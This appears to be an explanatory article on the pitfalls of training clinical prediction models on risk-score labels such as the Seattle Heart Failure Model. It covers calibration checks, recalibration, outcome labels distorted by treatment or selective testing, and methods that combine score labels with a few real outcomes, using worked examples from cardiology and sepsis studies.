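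### Telling a bad label from bad learning

With results for both the score and the model, researchers can work out where the errors come from.

| | Model agrees with the score | Model disagrees with the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Score is accurate** | The model's average predictions should also be accurate | Bad learning: the labels are sound, but the model does not reproduce them |
| **Score is inaccurate** | Bad label: the model has learned the score's errors | The model may be better or worse than the score, and only the outcomes can show which |

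Agreement here means that patients with similar predictions have an average score that matches those predictions. Individual patients' scores can still differ from their predictions, since a voice test can't recover everything that goes into the SHFM.

The O/E ratio splits neatly into the two kinds of error:

deaths / deaths the model predicts = (deaths / deaths the score predicts) × (deaths the score predicts / deaths the model predicts)

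In the cohort of 1,000, 475 patients died and the score predicted 300 deaths. Suppose a model trained on that score predicts 250. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) is 475/250, or 1.90. That is the score's own O/E ratio of 1.58 (475/300) multiplied by 1.20 (300/250), the factor by which the model underpredicts the score. Better training could remove the model's error in learning the score, but the model would still inherit the score's error and predict 175 too few deaths.

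If the model predicted 400 deaths instead, its O/E ratio would be 1.19 (1.58 × 0.75). Its total would be more accurate because it failed to match the score. That could be luck, so the researchers would need to check whether the improvement held within groups and in new patients before relying on it.

To help identify the problem, the developers can also train the model on half of the patients, then on all of them, and test both versions on the same new patients. If the version trained on all the patients predicts the score better but not the outcomes, the label is probably the problem. If it predicts neither better, the inputs may not contain enough information about the score, or the model may be too simple.

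Models trained on yes-or-no labels need a different comparison. The voice model estimates the probability that a patient's SHFM estimate is above 50%, so dividing the number of deaths by the sum of its outputs is meaningless. Researchers can compare how many patients died in the higher-risk and lower-risk groups, grouping patients first by the SHFM and then by the voice model. If many patients die in the SHFM's lower-risk group, the labels are too low. If few die there but many die in the voice model's lower-risk group, the model has failed to learn the labels.

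The usual measures of agreement can't replace this comparison. Two questions in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, apply directly to score labels: how did the developers define the label, and how does the tool perform on outcomes that matter? Readers can't answer either question about death from the voice study's 82% accuracy. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* states that accuracy, sensitivity and specificity provide no information about calibration, even when calculated from real outcomes.

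### Patients with the same score

A model whose predictions differ from the score it was trained on might have learned information about death that the score lacks. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a measure that can test this, the tied-pair AUROC. It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to a survivor with the same score. The score itself always gets 0.5, and so does a model that copies it perfectly.

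The researchers studied intensive care patients with sepsis, using the organ failure score SOFA-2. They trained 20 neural networks on 43 routine measurements from 23,293 admissions at a Massachusetts hospital and averaged the networks' outputs into a risk index. The training labels were real outcomes (death in hospital or discharge to hospice, which the researchers counted as death). They then tested the index on other patients from that hospital and on patients from health systems in Georgia and Pennsylvania.

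The table gives the tied-pair AUROC 24 hours after patients entered intensive care. APACHE II is another severity score, and lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

| | Massachusetts | Georgia | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| New index | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| SOFA-2 plus age | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| APACHE II | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Lactate | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 40 networks trained on random labels | 0.45 to 0.58 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.57 |

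The last row is a useful control because a network trained on random labels still combines vital signs and blood tests, and that combination may happen to track how ill patients are. A result of 0.58 could therefore mean very little, even with a narrow confidence interval. The index was well above this range at all three sites.

The lactate results show why a difference between groups isn't enough. At 7 of 15 SOFA-2 values, patients with high lactate had clearly worse outcomes than those with low lactate. But lactate separated patients with the same score little better than chance.

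The records lacked the data for several SOFA-2 rules, including those for urine output and for sedation and delirium, so some patients who tied on the calculated score might have had different full scores. Some of the index's advantage may reflect those differences.

The index also needed a separate calibration check. The actual odds of death were about 1.6 times the predicted odds in Georgia (calibration intercept 0.50) and about 1.9 times in Pennsylvania (intercept 0.66).

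Zhu and colleagues trained their index on outcomes, so their results don't show that a model trained on a score can do the same. Researchers could test this with the measure. Many patients have the same SOFA-2 score because it is a whole number, but the SHFM gives almost every patient a different value, so researchers would have to compare patients within narrow bands of SHFM scores. If the bands were too wide, a model could do well just by copying the score's ranking within each band.

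### Results by age group and care setting

Researchers should report calibration separately for each age group and care setting. The SHFM's accuracy differed greatly by age in Valencia and by care setting in Sweden.

Even a perfect calibration curve can hide errors within groups of patients. Suppose half of the patients with a predicted 20% risk of death are over 80 and have a true risk of 30%, while the other half are younger and have a true risk of 10%. Overall, 20% die, so the curve lies on the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues describe calibration for every combination of inputs as practically unachievable, but researchers can draw a separate curve for each important group, including age groups when the model doesn't use age as an input.

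Similarly, at 11 of 15 SOFA-2 values in the sepsis study, patients over 75 had a clearly higher risk of death or hospice discharge than patients aged 18 to 40 with the same score. A label computed from SOFA-2 would treat these older and younger patients as equally ill.

The same study shows that a good average can hide harm to one group. The researchers simulated a shortage of critical care in which a hospital treated the patients most likely to survive. When it used the index instead of SOFA-2, the hospital denied care to 15.5 fewer eventual survivors per 1,000 patients on average. But among patients over 75 in Pennsylvania, it denied care to 168 more eventual survivors per 1,000. The cause was a rule that gave younger patients priority when there were too few places for everyone at the same level of severity. When the researchers replaced this rule with a lottery, the difference fell to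 12 per 1,000, and its confidence interval included zero.

Each group needs enough patients. At a mortality of 22.7%, a standard error of 0.1 in each of four age groups would take about 1,364 patients in total if the groups were the same size, and more if they weren't. Researchers should also choose the groups in advance, because with many small groups, a few will look badly calibrated by chance.

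### Do the predictions improve decisions?

A calibration error matters most when it changes what doctors do. Decision curve analysis measures this with net benefit, which counts the patients whom doctors treat correctly and subtracts a penalty for those they treat unnecessarily. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least *t*, the net benefit is

TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

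TP is the number of treated patients who have the event, FP is the number of treated patients who don't, and *n* is the total number of patients. The threshold determines the penalty for each unnecessary treatment. A doctor who is willing to treat at a risk of 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment subtracts one-ninth of what a necessary one adds.

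Van Calster and colleagues give an example with 894 women due to have surgery for an ovarian tumour, 434 of whom had cancer. A model called ADNEX estimated the risk of cancer, and the threshold for more extensive surgery was an estimated risk of 10%.

| Who has extensive surgery | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the model selects | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
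| Everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.443. Compared with extensive surgery for everyone, the model spares 296 women an unnecessary operation but misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the missed cancers offset 180 of the avoided operations. The remaining 116 are equivalent to about 13 more correctly treated cancers.

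A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds. At every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range clinicians considered reasonable, ADNEX did better than treating everyone or treating nobody, although its O/E ratio was 1.23. A model with imperfect calibration can therefore still be useful.

The cohort of 1,000 shows when poor calibration does harm. The table gives the net benefit of treating patients according to the score, according to their true risks, or without selection.

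| Threshold | Score | True risks | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 30% | 0.214 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 38% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.153 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.100 | −0.050 |

At a treatment threshold of 30%, doctors would do better to treat everyone than to use the score, which leaves out 500 patients with a true risk of 35%. At 38%, the score selects exactly the right patients. At 50%, it selects nobody, although half of the patients have a true risk of 60%. The score and the true risks both have an AUC of 0.625, so the AUC doesn't reflect these differences. A model that copied the score perfectly would have the same net benefit as the score.

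A model's net benefit needs to be higher than that of treating everyone, as well as positive. The breast cancer model had a positive net benefit at every threshold up to 79%, but below 38% it was no better than treating everyone.

Doctors and patients should choose the thresholds before the analysis, based on the benefits and harms of treatment. Researchers often pick the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine.

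### Two recent tests of heart failure models

Reitsma and colleagues thoroughly validated LIFE-Preserved, the score for heart failure with a preserved ejection fraction. They tested it on data from two trials and three registries, which together had 28,062 patients and 9,930 events (heart failure admissions or cardiovascular deaths). The numbers in the table are slightly lower because the researchers excluded patients who would have passed the age of 90 before the end of the prediction period.

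| Data | Patients tested | Years predicted | O/E ratio, women | O/E ratio, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPEROR-Preserved (trial) | 3,928 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| TOPCAT-Americas (trial) | 1,495 | 4 | Predictions matched events | Predictions matched events |
| NHS England (registry) | 15,795 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| HF-Particles, Poland (registry) | 838 | 8 | Predictions matched events | Predictions matched events |
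| US Veterans Affairs (registry) | 4,499 | 10 | Predictions matched events | Predictions matched events |

The pooled C-statistic was 0.714 in the trials (95% confidence interval 0.652 to 0.775) and 0.658 in the registries (0.599 to 0.717). Reitsma and colleagues suggest that this type of heart failure is diagnosed more precisely in trials, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could also be due to chance.

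After the researchers corrected the predictions for EMPEROR-Preserved and NHS England, the predictions matched the observed events, partly because the correction was derived from the same patients. The researchers recommend the uncorrected version for everyday use because they consider the Swedish registry behind it most representative of ordinary practice. An English hospital might reasonably disagree, since the uncorrected version predicted about a quarter more events than occurred in English patients.

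In those patients, the model also underestimated deaths from other causes. This may explain part of the overestimate, because people who die of something else can't later be admitted for heart failure.

The ten-year result is less certain than it looks because more than three-quarters of the Veterans Affairs patients had less than seven years of follow-up. NT-proBNP, one of the model's inputs, was also missing for all the patients. Only 1% were women, so these data provide little evidence of how well the model works for women over ten years.

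LIFE-HF is a similar model for patients with a reduced ejection fraction. Reitsma and colleagues describe it as externally validated, but Turgeon, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation of the LIFE-HF clinical prediction model*, note that nobody independent of its developers had tested it before. They tested the model on 801 participants from GUIDE-IT, a North American trial. People could join the trial only if their heart failure had led to a hospital stay, an emergency visit or intravenous diuretics in the previous year, according to *Baseline NT-proBNP nonresponse score and health status measures in assessing treatment responses*.

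| One-year outcome | AUC | O/E ratio | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.77 (0.72 to 0.82) | 1.28 (1.01 to 1.54) | 1.58 (1.20 to 1.95) |
| Death or heart failure hospitalisation | 0.69 (0.64 to 0.73) | 1.40 (1.25 to 1.54) | 0.82 (0.63 to 1.00) |

LIFE-HF underestimated both risks, which fits the SHFM's results in patients who had recently been in hospital. The slope of 1.58 for death means the predictions were too close together. If two patients have predicted risks of 10% and 20%, the second has 2.25 times the predicted odds of dying. With this slope, their actual odds would differ by a factor of about 3.6 (2.25^1.58). Because the predictions were also too low overall, LIFE-HF underestimated risk most in the patients at highest risk.

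Turgeon and colleagues also drew decision curves. The predictions of death had a net benefit over a broad range of thresholds despite their poor calibration, but the predictions of death or hospitalisation did not.

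## Correcting or replacing the label

A developer who finds that a score is wrong for the target patients can correct it, switch to a score built on similar patients, or train the model on outcomes instead of a score. These remedies need different amounts of outcome data, and each leaves some error.

| Remedy | Outcome data needed | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shift every predicted risk | Total deaths in the target population | Wrong ranking, and errors that differ between groups |
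| Use a score built on hospital patients | None to compute it, some to check it | Poor calibration in new hospitals, and often a shorter time horizon |
| Train on outcomes | An outcome for every training patient | Distortions from treatment and from missing outcomes |
| Combine many score labels with a few outcomes | Outcomes for a random sample | Chance error from the small sample |

### Recalibrating a score

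Recalibration adjusts predicted risks to match the event rates of the target population. The simplest version adds the same number to the log-odds of every prediction. Among the Swedish hospital patients, the SHFM predicted an average one-year mortality of 10.6%, but 22.7% died. The shift is

logit(0.227) − logit(0.106) = −1.225 + 2.132 ≈ 0.91

Adding 0.91 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A predicted risk of 20% (odds of 0.25) therefore becomes about 38% (odds of about 0.62).

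This figure is approximate because the calculation treats all patients as if they had the average risk. Suppose half of the patients had a predicted risk of 3% and half had 18.2%, which also averages 10.6%. Adding 0.91 would raise the average to only about 21%. Reaching 22.7% would take a shift of 1.0, which would turn a prediction of 20% into 40%. A developer who has every patient's prediction can find the exact shift by trial and error. This requires knowing how many patients died, but not which ones.

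The SHFM is a survival model, so a developer could instead multiply its predicted death rates by a constant. For the Swedish patients the constant is about 2.3. The two methods agree closely at low risks but not at high ones.

| Original one-year risk | After shifting the log-odds by 0.91 | After multiplying the death rate by 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 11% |
| 10% | 22% | 21% |
| 20% | 38% | 40% |
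| 50% | 71% | 80% |

Total deaths can't show which method is better. For that, the developer needs individual outcomes, especially among the patients at highest risk.

The death rate also has to come from the patients being scored. A developer who lacks that rate might borrow one from another hospital or country, but this can make the score very inaccurate. If a Japanese developer recalibrated a score to the British death rate that Nagai and colleagues reported, the score would predict more than twice as many deaths as occurred among the Japanese patients.

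#### What a single shift can't fix

Adding the same number to every patient's log-odds leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC does not change. A score that ranks a frail patient below a healthier one will still do so after this recalibration.

A single shift also can't correct an error that varies with age. In Valencia, the hazard ratio compared with outpatients who had the same SHFM score was 0.95 for patients under 65 but 2.36 for those aged 80 and over. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of both, all with a score of 20%. If the score is right for outpatients, the true risks are about 19% and 41%. Recalibration would give everyone the average, 30%, which is 11 points too low for the older patients and 11 points too high for the younger ones, whose original scores were nearly accurate.

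A separate shift for each age group would solve this problem, provided that each group has enough deaths to estimate it.

#### Before training or afterwards?

A developer who wants to convert the score to yes-or-no labels should recalibrate it first. With a shift of 0.91, a true one-year risk of 50% corresponds to an original score of about 29%, so patients with scores between 29% and 50% should get a label of 1. Without the correction they get a 0, the same label as a patient with a score of 5%. The training labels then don't distinguish these patients, and adjusting the model's output later can't fully restore the distinction.

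If the labels are the scores themselves, it matters much less whether the correction is made before or after training. In the earlier cohort of 1,000 inpatients, the voice test split patients into two groups with true risks of 40% and 55%, but a model trained on the score predicted 24% and 36%. The shift for that cohort is 0.79. Applying it to the labels before training gives predictions of about 40% and 55%, and applying it to the model's output gives 41% and 55%.

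The choice then depends on the available data. To correct the labels, a developer can use any suitable hospital database that has the score's inputs and dates of death, even if it has no voice recordings. The correction can also use information that the model will not have. For example, a developer can correct the labels separately for each age group and then train a voice model that does not use age.

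To correct the output, the developer needs patients with both a recording and a known outcome, but this also corrects the average error the model made in learning the score. A developer with both kinds of data could correct the labels first and then check whether the output needs further adjustment.

#### Heart failure scores in four regions

*Regional Validation and Recalibration of Clinical Predictive Models* tests two ways of recalibrating three North American scores in patients admitted with acute heart failure. One shifted the predictions, and the other also changed their slope. The researchers applied each correction to the whole international trial and then separately to North America, South America, Eastern Europe and Western Europe.

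The table shows the error that 90% of patients fell below, in percentage points. Each figure is the highest that the researchers reported for any region.

| Correction | GWTG-HF (death in hospital) | OPTIME-CHF (60 days) | EFFECT (one year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 51 | 18 |
| One shift for all regions | 3.8 | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| One shift and slope for all regions | 3.7 | 7.5 | 12.9 |
| Separate shift for each region | 3.4 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
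| Separate shift and slope for each region | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.1 |

Only the last correction worked well for all three scores. OPTIME-CHF and EFFECT had slopes below 1 in every region, so their predictions were too spread out, which a shift can't fix. The errors for GWTG-HF look small because only 2.8% of patients died in hospital. None of the corrections improved how the scores ranked patients, so GWTG-HF was still barely better than chance in South America.

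These results are probably optimistic because the researchers estimated and tested the corrections on the same patients. South America had 586 patients and an in-hospital mortality of 4.1%, so its correction for GWTG-HF depends on only about 24 deaths.

The one-year death rate is also uncertain. The researchers left out 1,471 patients who were last known to be alive but had less than nine months of follow-up. Among the rest, 26.7% died within a year, while EFFECT predicted 22.7%. If all the excluded patients had survived the year, the death rate would have been about 17%. EFFECT might therefore have overestimated risk, in which case recalibrating it to 26.7% would have made its predictions worse.

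#### Recalibration and treatment decisions

A Norwegian study of high blood pressure shows that a simple correction can make a score useful again. In *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, Schjerven, Ingeström and colleagues (2024) followed 17,852 people for 11 years. All had normal blood pressure at the start, and 24% developed hypertension. They compared several new machine learning models with the Framingham risk model, an American formula, on 5,356 people whose data they had not used for training.

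| | AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham, original | 0.786 | 11.5 points |
| Framingham, recalibrated | 0.786 | 1.0 point |
| Best new model | 0.795 | 1.6 points |

The original formula overestimated risk so much that its net benefit was negative at higher treatment thresholds. Recalibrating it by estimating a single number brought its decision curve close to those of the best new models.

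The correction helped less in people with the lowest blood pressure. Among those who started below 120/80, the average error fell only from 2.9 to 2.5 points. The study also lost about a third of its eligible participants to follow-up, but reweighting the data to account for this barely changed the performance of one of the new models.

### Scores built on hospital patients

A score built on hospital patients may include information that matters more on a ward than in a clinic. For example, the 2025 review *Prognostic Models in Heart Failure* describes the ADHERE risk tree, which classifies patients by systolic blood pressure and two blood tests, urea nitrogen and creatinine. Both tests reflect kidney function, which the SHFM leaves out.

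*Validation and Comparison of Seven Mortality Prediction Models for Hospitalized Patients* (Lagu, Pekow and colleagues, 2016) compared the seven models using the records of 13,163 Americans admitted with heart failure, 4.3% of whom died in hospital. Four models built for heart failure from clinical data had C-statistics of 0.68 to 0.70, while two models based on administrative data reached 0.76 and 0.81.

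The remaining model, LAPS2, reached 0.80, although its developers did not design it for heart failure. It uses laboratory results to measure how ill a patient is, whatever the disease.

Lagu and colleagues judged all seven models acceptable, but a developer shouldn't treat them as interchangeable sources of labels. The highest predicted mortality was 12.8% for two of the models and 23.1% for another, so a very sick patient's label could depend heavily on the choice of model.

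All seven comparisons used death in hospital as the outcome. Wei and colleagues list EFFECT and one version of GWTG-HF among the models for 30-day outcomes, so these comparisons do not show how well those two models predict deaths after discharge.

Other scores cover later deaths. The review *Prognostic Models to Trigger Palliative Care Referrals in Heart Failure* describes EPICTER, a 2022 score for death within six months. Its developers built it on 1,709 hospital patients and tested it on 1,139 others from the same study. MEESSI, a score for emergency patients, predicts death within 30 days. In an external test, it ranked 1,247 patients well by risk but overestimated risk in the highest-risk groups.

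| Score | Deaths predicted | AUC in patients not used to build it |
|---|---|---|
| ADHERE | In hospital | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| LAPS2 | In hospital | 0.80 |
| MEESSI | Within 30 days | 0.80 |
| OPTIME-CHF | Within 60 days | 0.72 |
| EPICTER | Within six months | 0.68 |
| EFFECT | Within a year | 0.66 |

The AUCs come from different groups of patients, so small differences between them mean little. EPICTER's developers did not report its calibration, so anyone using its predicted risks as labels would have to check the calibration first.

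A score can also depend on measurements taken after the recording it is meant to label. ELAN-HF, which Salah, Stienen and colleagues (2019) tested in *External Validation of the ELAN-HF Score, Predicting 6-Month All-Cause Mortality*, uses both the level of NT-proBNP and its percentage change. A doctor can calculate the change only after a second blood test, so a developer can't use the score to label a voice recording from the day of admission until that test is done.

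None of these scores predicts five-year mortality, so a developer who switches to one will usually have to shorten the model's time horizon. A one-year risk model with reasonably accurate labels is more useful than a five-year model whose labels nobody has checked in similar patients.

### Training on outcomes

Developers can avoid inheriting a score's errors by training on the outcome they care about. Emma Pierson, David Cutler and colleagues did this in an influential 2021 paper, *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. Doctors usually grade knee arthritis from X-rays using a scale developed decades earlier in white British populations. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain instead of this grade.

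Black patients in the study had more knee pain than white patients. The standard grade accounted for only 9% of this difference, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grade omitted. A network trained on the grade would have been unlikely to learn it.

#### TRisk

*A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* (Rao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes TRisk, a model trained on recorded deaths among patients with heart failure. TRisk uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It processes a patient's medical history as a sequence of diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures, each marked with the patient's age at the time.

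The researchers used the records of 403,534 patients from 1,418 English general practices, linked to hospital and national death records. They trained TRisk on patients from three-quarters of the practices and tested it on 99,382 patients from the rest. TRisk had a C-statistic of 0.845 for death within three years, compared with 0.728 for a version of MAGGIC. With a 50% risk threshold for both models, TRisk wrongly flagged 31% fewer survivors and missed 24% fewer deaths.

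Rao and colleagues had refitted MAGGIC to deaths in the same English data, so MAGGIC and TRisk both learned from outcomes, and both were well calibrated. TRisk's advantage came from its inputs and design, so the study did not compare outcome labels with score labels.

This version of MAGGIC was also at a disadvantage because much of its input data was missing. The records had no ejection fractions, so the researchers substituted a broad category, which was itself unknown for about three-quarters of patients. NYHA class was missing for 96.6% of patients, so they estimated it. The original MAGGIC score might do better with complete data, although its C-statistic in other studies has also been around 0.73.

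Models trained on outcomes still need local data. Further training TRisk on 40% of a group of 21,767 heart failure patients from a Boston hospital raised its C-statistic in the remaining patients by about 0.04, to 0.802, and improved calibration.

How the researchers chose the starting date may also affect the predicted risks. For each patient, they picked one random day between diagnosis and the end of the record, which for many patients was death. A patient who lived for one year therefore counted as much as one who lived for ten, although the second could attend clinic for ten times as long. Long-term survivors would be more common on an ordinary clinic day than in the study, so TRisk's predictions for clinic patients could be too high on average. Testing would not reveal this, because the researchers chose the starting dates in the test data the same way.

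A simpler model may offer much of the benefit. Ahmed, Rao and Rahimi used what they had learned from a transformer to build an 11-variable model for 373,389 English patients (*Development and validation of a parsimonious AI-based risk score for mortality*). Its inputs include age, body mass index and a history of cancer, and it needs no specialised tests. Its C-statistic was 0.801, compared with 0.735 for the adapted MAGGIC score.

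Few researchers have voice recordings from thousands of patients with known outcomes. The rest could check a model like this one in local hospital patients, then use it to label their recordings. The labels would still be risk scores, but they would come from a recent model that accounts for illnesses outside the heart.

### Problems with outcome labels

#### Treatment changes the outcome

A patient's outcome reflects the treatment they received. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) explains how this can make dangerous conditions look safe. Suppose patients with a warning sign have a 50% risk of death without treatment, but doctors always treat them, which cuts the risk to 5%. Patients without the sign have a 10% risk. A model trained to predict death in these patients will learn that the sign lowers risk.

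That prediction is accurate as long as doctors keep treating the sign. It becomes dangerous if a hospital uses the model to decide who needs treatment, because patients with the sign would appear to need it least.

Dyagilev and Saria suggest asking clinicians which of two patient states is more severe and training a model to reproduce these comparisons. Clinicians often find this easier than assigning a number to severity, and their answers depend less on which treatments the patients later received. The researchers used the method to build a severity score for sepsis, with comparisons they generated from a clinical guideline. The score ranks patients but does not give a probability of death, and any errors in the guideline carry over into it.

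#### Some outcomes are known only for selected patients

Hospitals record some diagnoses only in patients whom doctors decide to test. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied this problem in models used to detect blocked coronary arteries from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm a blockage by cardiac catheterisation, threading a thin tube into the arteries.

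A doctor may send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation because of severe chest pain or a worrying blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore more likely to have a blockage than untested patients with normal ECGs. In the following invented example, doctors test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG, but test people with a normal ECG mostly when they have other signs of disease.

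| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a blockage | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Tested patients | 125 | 900 |
| Blockages among tested patients | 80 (64%) | 270 (30%) |
| Blockages among untested patients | 20 of 875 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained only on the tested patients' ECGs will learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk, even though it means a lower risk among untested patients.

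The researchers found a similar reversal in data from an American emergency department. They trained three ECG models on catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. The models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 in catheterised patients. For predicting serious heart problems or death within 30 days in patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the models had AUCs of 0.38 to 0.48.

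The two sets of AUCs measure different outcomes, so selection does not explain the whole gap between them. But an AUC below 0.5 means that higher predictions went with lower risk. The reversal also appeared for deaths alone, with AUCs of 0.39 to 0.44.

The choice of label greatly affected performance. The researchers trained more models on Chinese patients, who had all undergone catheterisation, and tested them on the same untested American patients. A model trained to recognise heart attacks from a completely blocked artery, which often change the ECG, had an AUC of 0.71. One trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.31.

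In a simulation, researchers tried to correct the problem by giving more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones. This failed when the weights were based only on information available to the model. It worked when the weights were based on the true probability of testing, which depended on clinical signs the model did not have. Hospitals rarely record every reason for a doctor's decision, so this correction will often be incomplete.

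Death is less vulnerable to this problem than a diagnosis that requires an invasive test, because a national register covers people whether or not doctors tested them. That makes death a better outcome label, but treatment can still distort it.

### Combining score labels with a few outcomes

A developer with thousands of score labels and a few hundred outcomes can use both. Xia and Wainwright (2024), in *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training*, describe a procedure that suits this situation:

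1. In the patients with known outcomes, train a first model to predict the outcome from the score and the other inputs.
2. Use this model to estimate the risk of every patient whose outcome is unknown.
3. Train the final model on all the patients, with the real outcomes where they exist and the estimated risks elsewhere. The final model does not use the score as an input.

The score helps predict the outcome here, so the first model can learn that a score of 20% corresponds to a true risk of 35%. Suppose the developer follows up a random 200 of the 1,000 inpatients in the cohort, 100 from each score group. About 35 will die in the group scored 20%, and about 60 in the group scored 40%. The estimated risks will typically be within 5 percentage points of the true ones, while the original scores were 15 and 20 points too low.

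Xia and Wainwright tested the method in a simulation with 1,000 examples, 200 of which had true labels. They made the other labels increasingly unreliable. A model that treated the unreliable labels as true got steadily worse, while their method's error stayed about the same.

The estimated risks should remain probabilities when used as labels. If everyone with an estimated risk of 60% gets a label of 1, the final model learns to predict 100% for them. If the software accepts only yes-or-no labels, a developer can draw each of these patients' labels at random, with a 60% chance of a 1.

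The theory assumes that the patients with known outcomes are a random sample. If a hospital knows the outcomes only of patients who returned to its clinic, the first model will learn from people who survived long enough to return. A developer should choose the patients at random and then try hard to trace all of them.

#### Changing a few of the score's weights

Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, offers a method for correcting the score itself. It starts with the published weights and refits them to a small number of local outcomes, with a penalty for each change:

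error on local outcomes + λ × (sum of the absolute changes in the weights)

A large λ keeps the new weights close to the published ones. Because of the penalty's form, most weights usually stay exactly the same, and only those with strong evidence against them change. The developer does not need the original patients' records.

This method works best when only a few weights are wrong. Bastani found an example in diabetes prediction, where some hospitals recorded obesity as a diagnosis more often than others, even though their patients had similar body mass indexes. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 150 local outcomes, the method did almost as well when few weights were wrong as it would have if the errors had been known in advance. When all the weights were wrong, it did only slightly better than a simpler method that pooled the two datasets and counted local patients more heavily.

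The SHFM might suit this approach because much of its error in Valencia varied with age. A developer could let the weight for age and the overall level of risk change while keeping most of the other weights. Reweighting existing inputs can't fully make up for information the score lacks, such as frailty, but the developer could add frailty as a new input with a starting weight of zero.

*Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (Xu, Maity and Dubin, 2025) used a similar method to adapt a general model to 17 groups of intensive care patients, each with a different diagnosis. In one group of 954 patients, 75 of whom died, a regression model trained on that group alone had an AUC of 0.81, while the general model had an AUC of 0.84 both before and after it was corrected for the group. The main benefit of the corrections was better calibration,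 and poor calibration is the main problem with the SHFM in hospital.

### When no remedy is possible

A developer who has no outcome data, suitable death rate or better score can still publish the model, but should describe it as predicting the original score. For the voice study, an accurate claim would be that a model using five voice measurements matched the SHFM's five-year risk category for 24 of 29 hospitalised patients. It would be wrong to call this 83% accuracy in predicting death, or to present the model's output to doctors as a patient's risk of dying.

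The distinction belongs in the title and abstract, because many people read nothing else. The developer should also state there that the SHFM has underestimated mortality in similar patients.

Reporting standards already cover most of the necessary detail. Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, define the outcome and its time horizon, explain how and when they assessed it, and say why they chose it. They also report how the development and evaluation data differ in setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors. When the labels come from a score, researchers should report these details for the score as well as for the new model. They should say when they measured the score's inputs and how they handled missing ones, since either can change a patient's label.

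TRIPOD+AI covers reporting, so a study can follow it completely and still use bad labels. PROBAST+AI is the tool for judging whether the labels suit the intended use.

Regulators usually call the ground truth the "reference standard". In their 2021 joint principles for machine learning in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts advise developers to use the best available methods to establish the reference standard and to understand its limitations. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they established the standard and how uncertain it is.

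To meet that request, the developer would need to describe the SHFM's errors in hospital patients. A confidence interval around the voice model's 83% agreement would not be enough alone, because it reflects only the uncertainty from the small number of patients.
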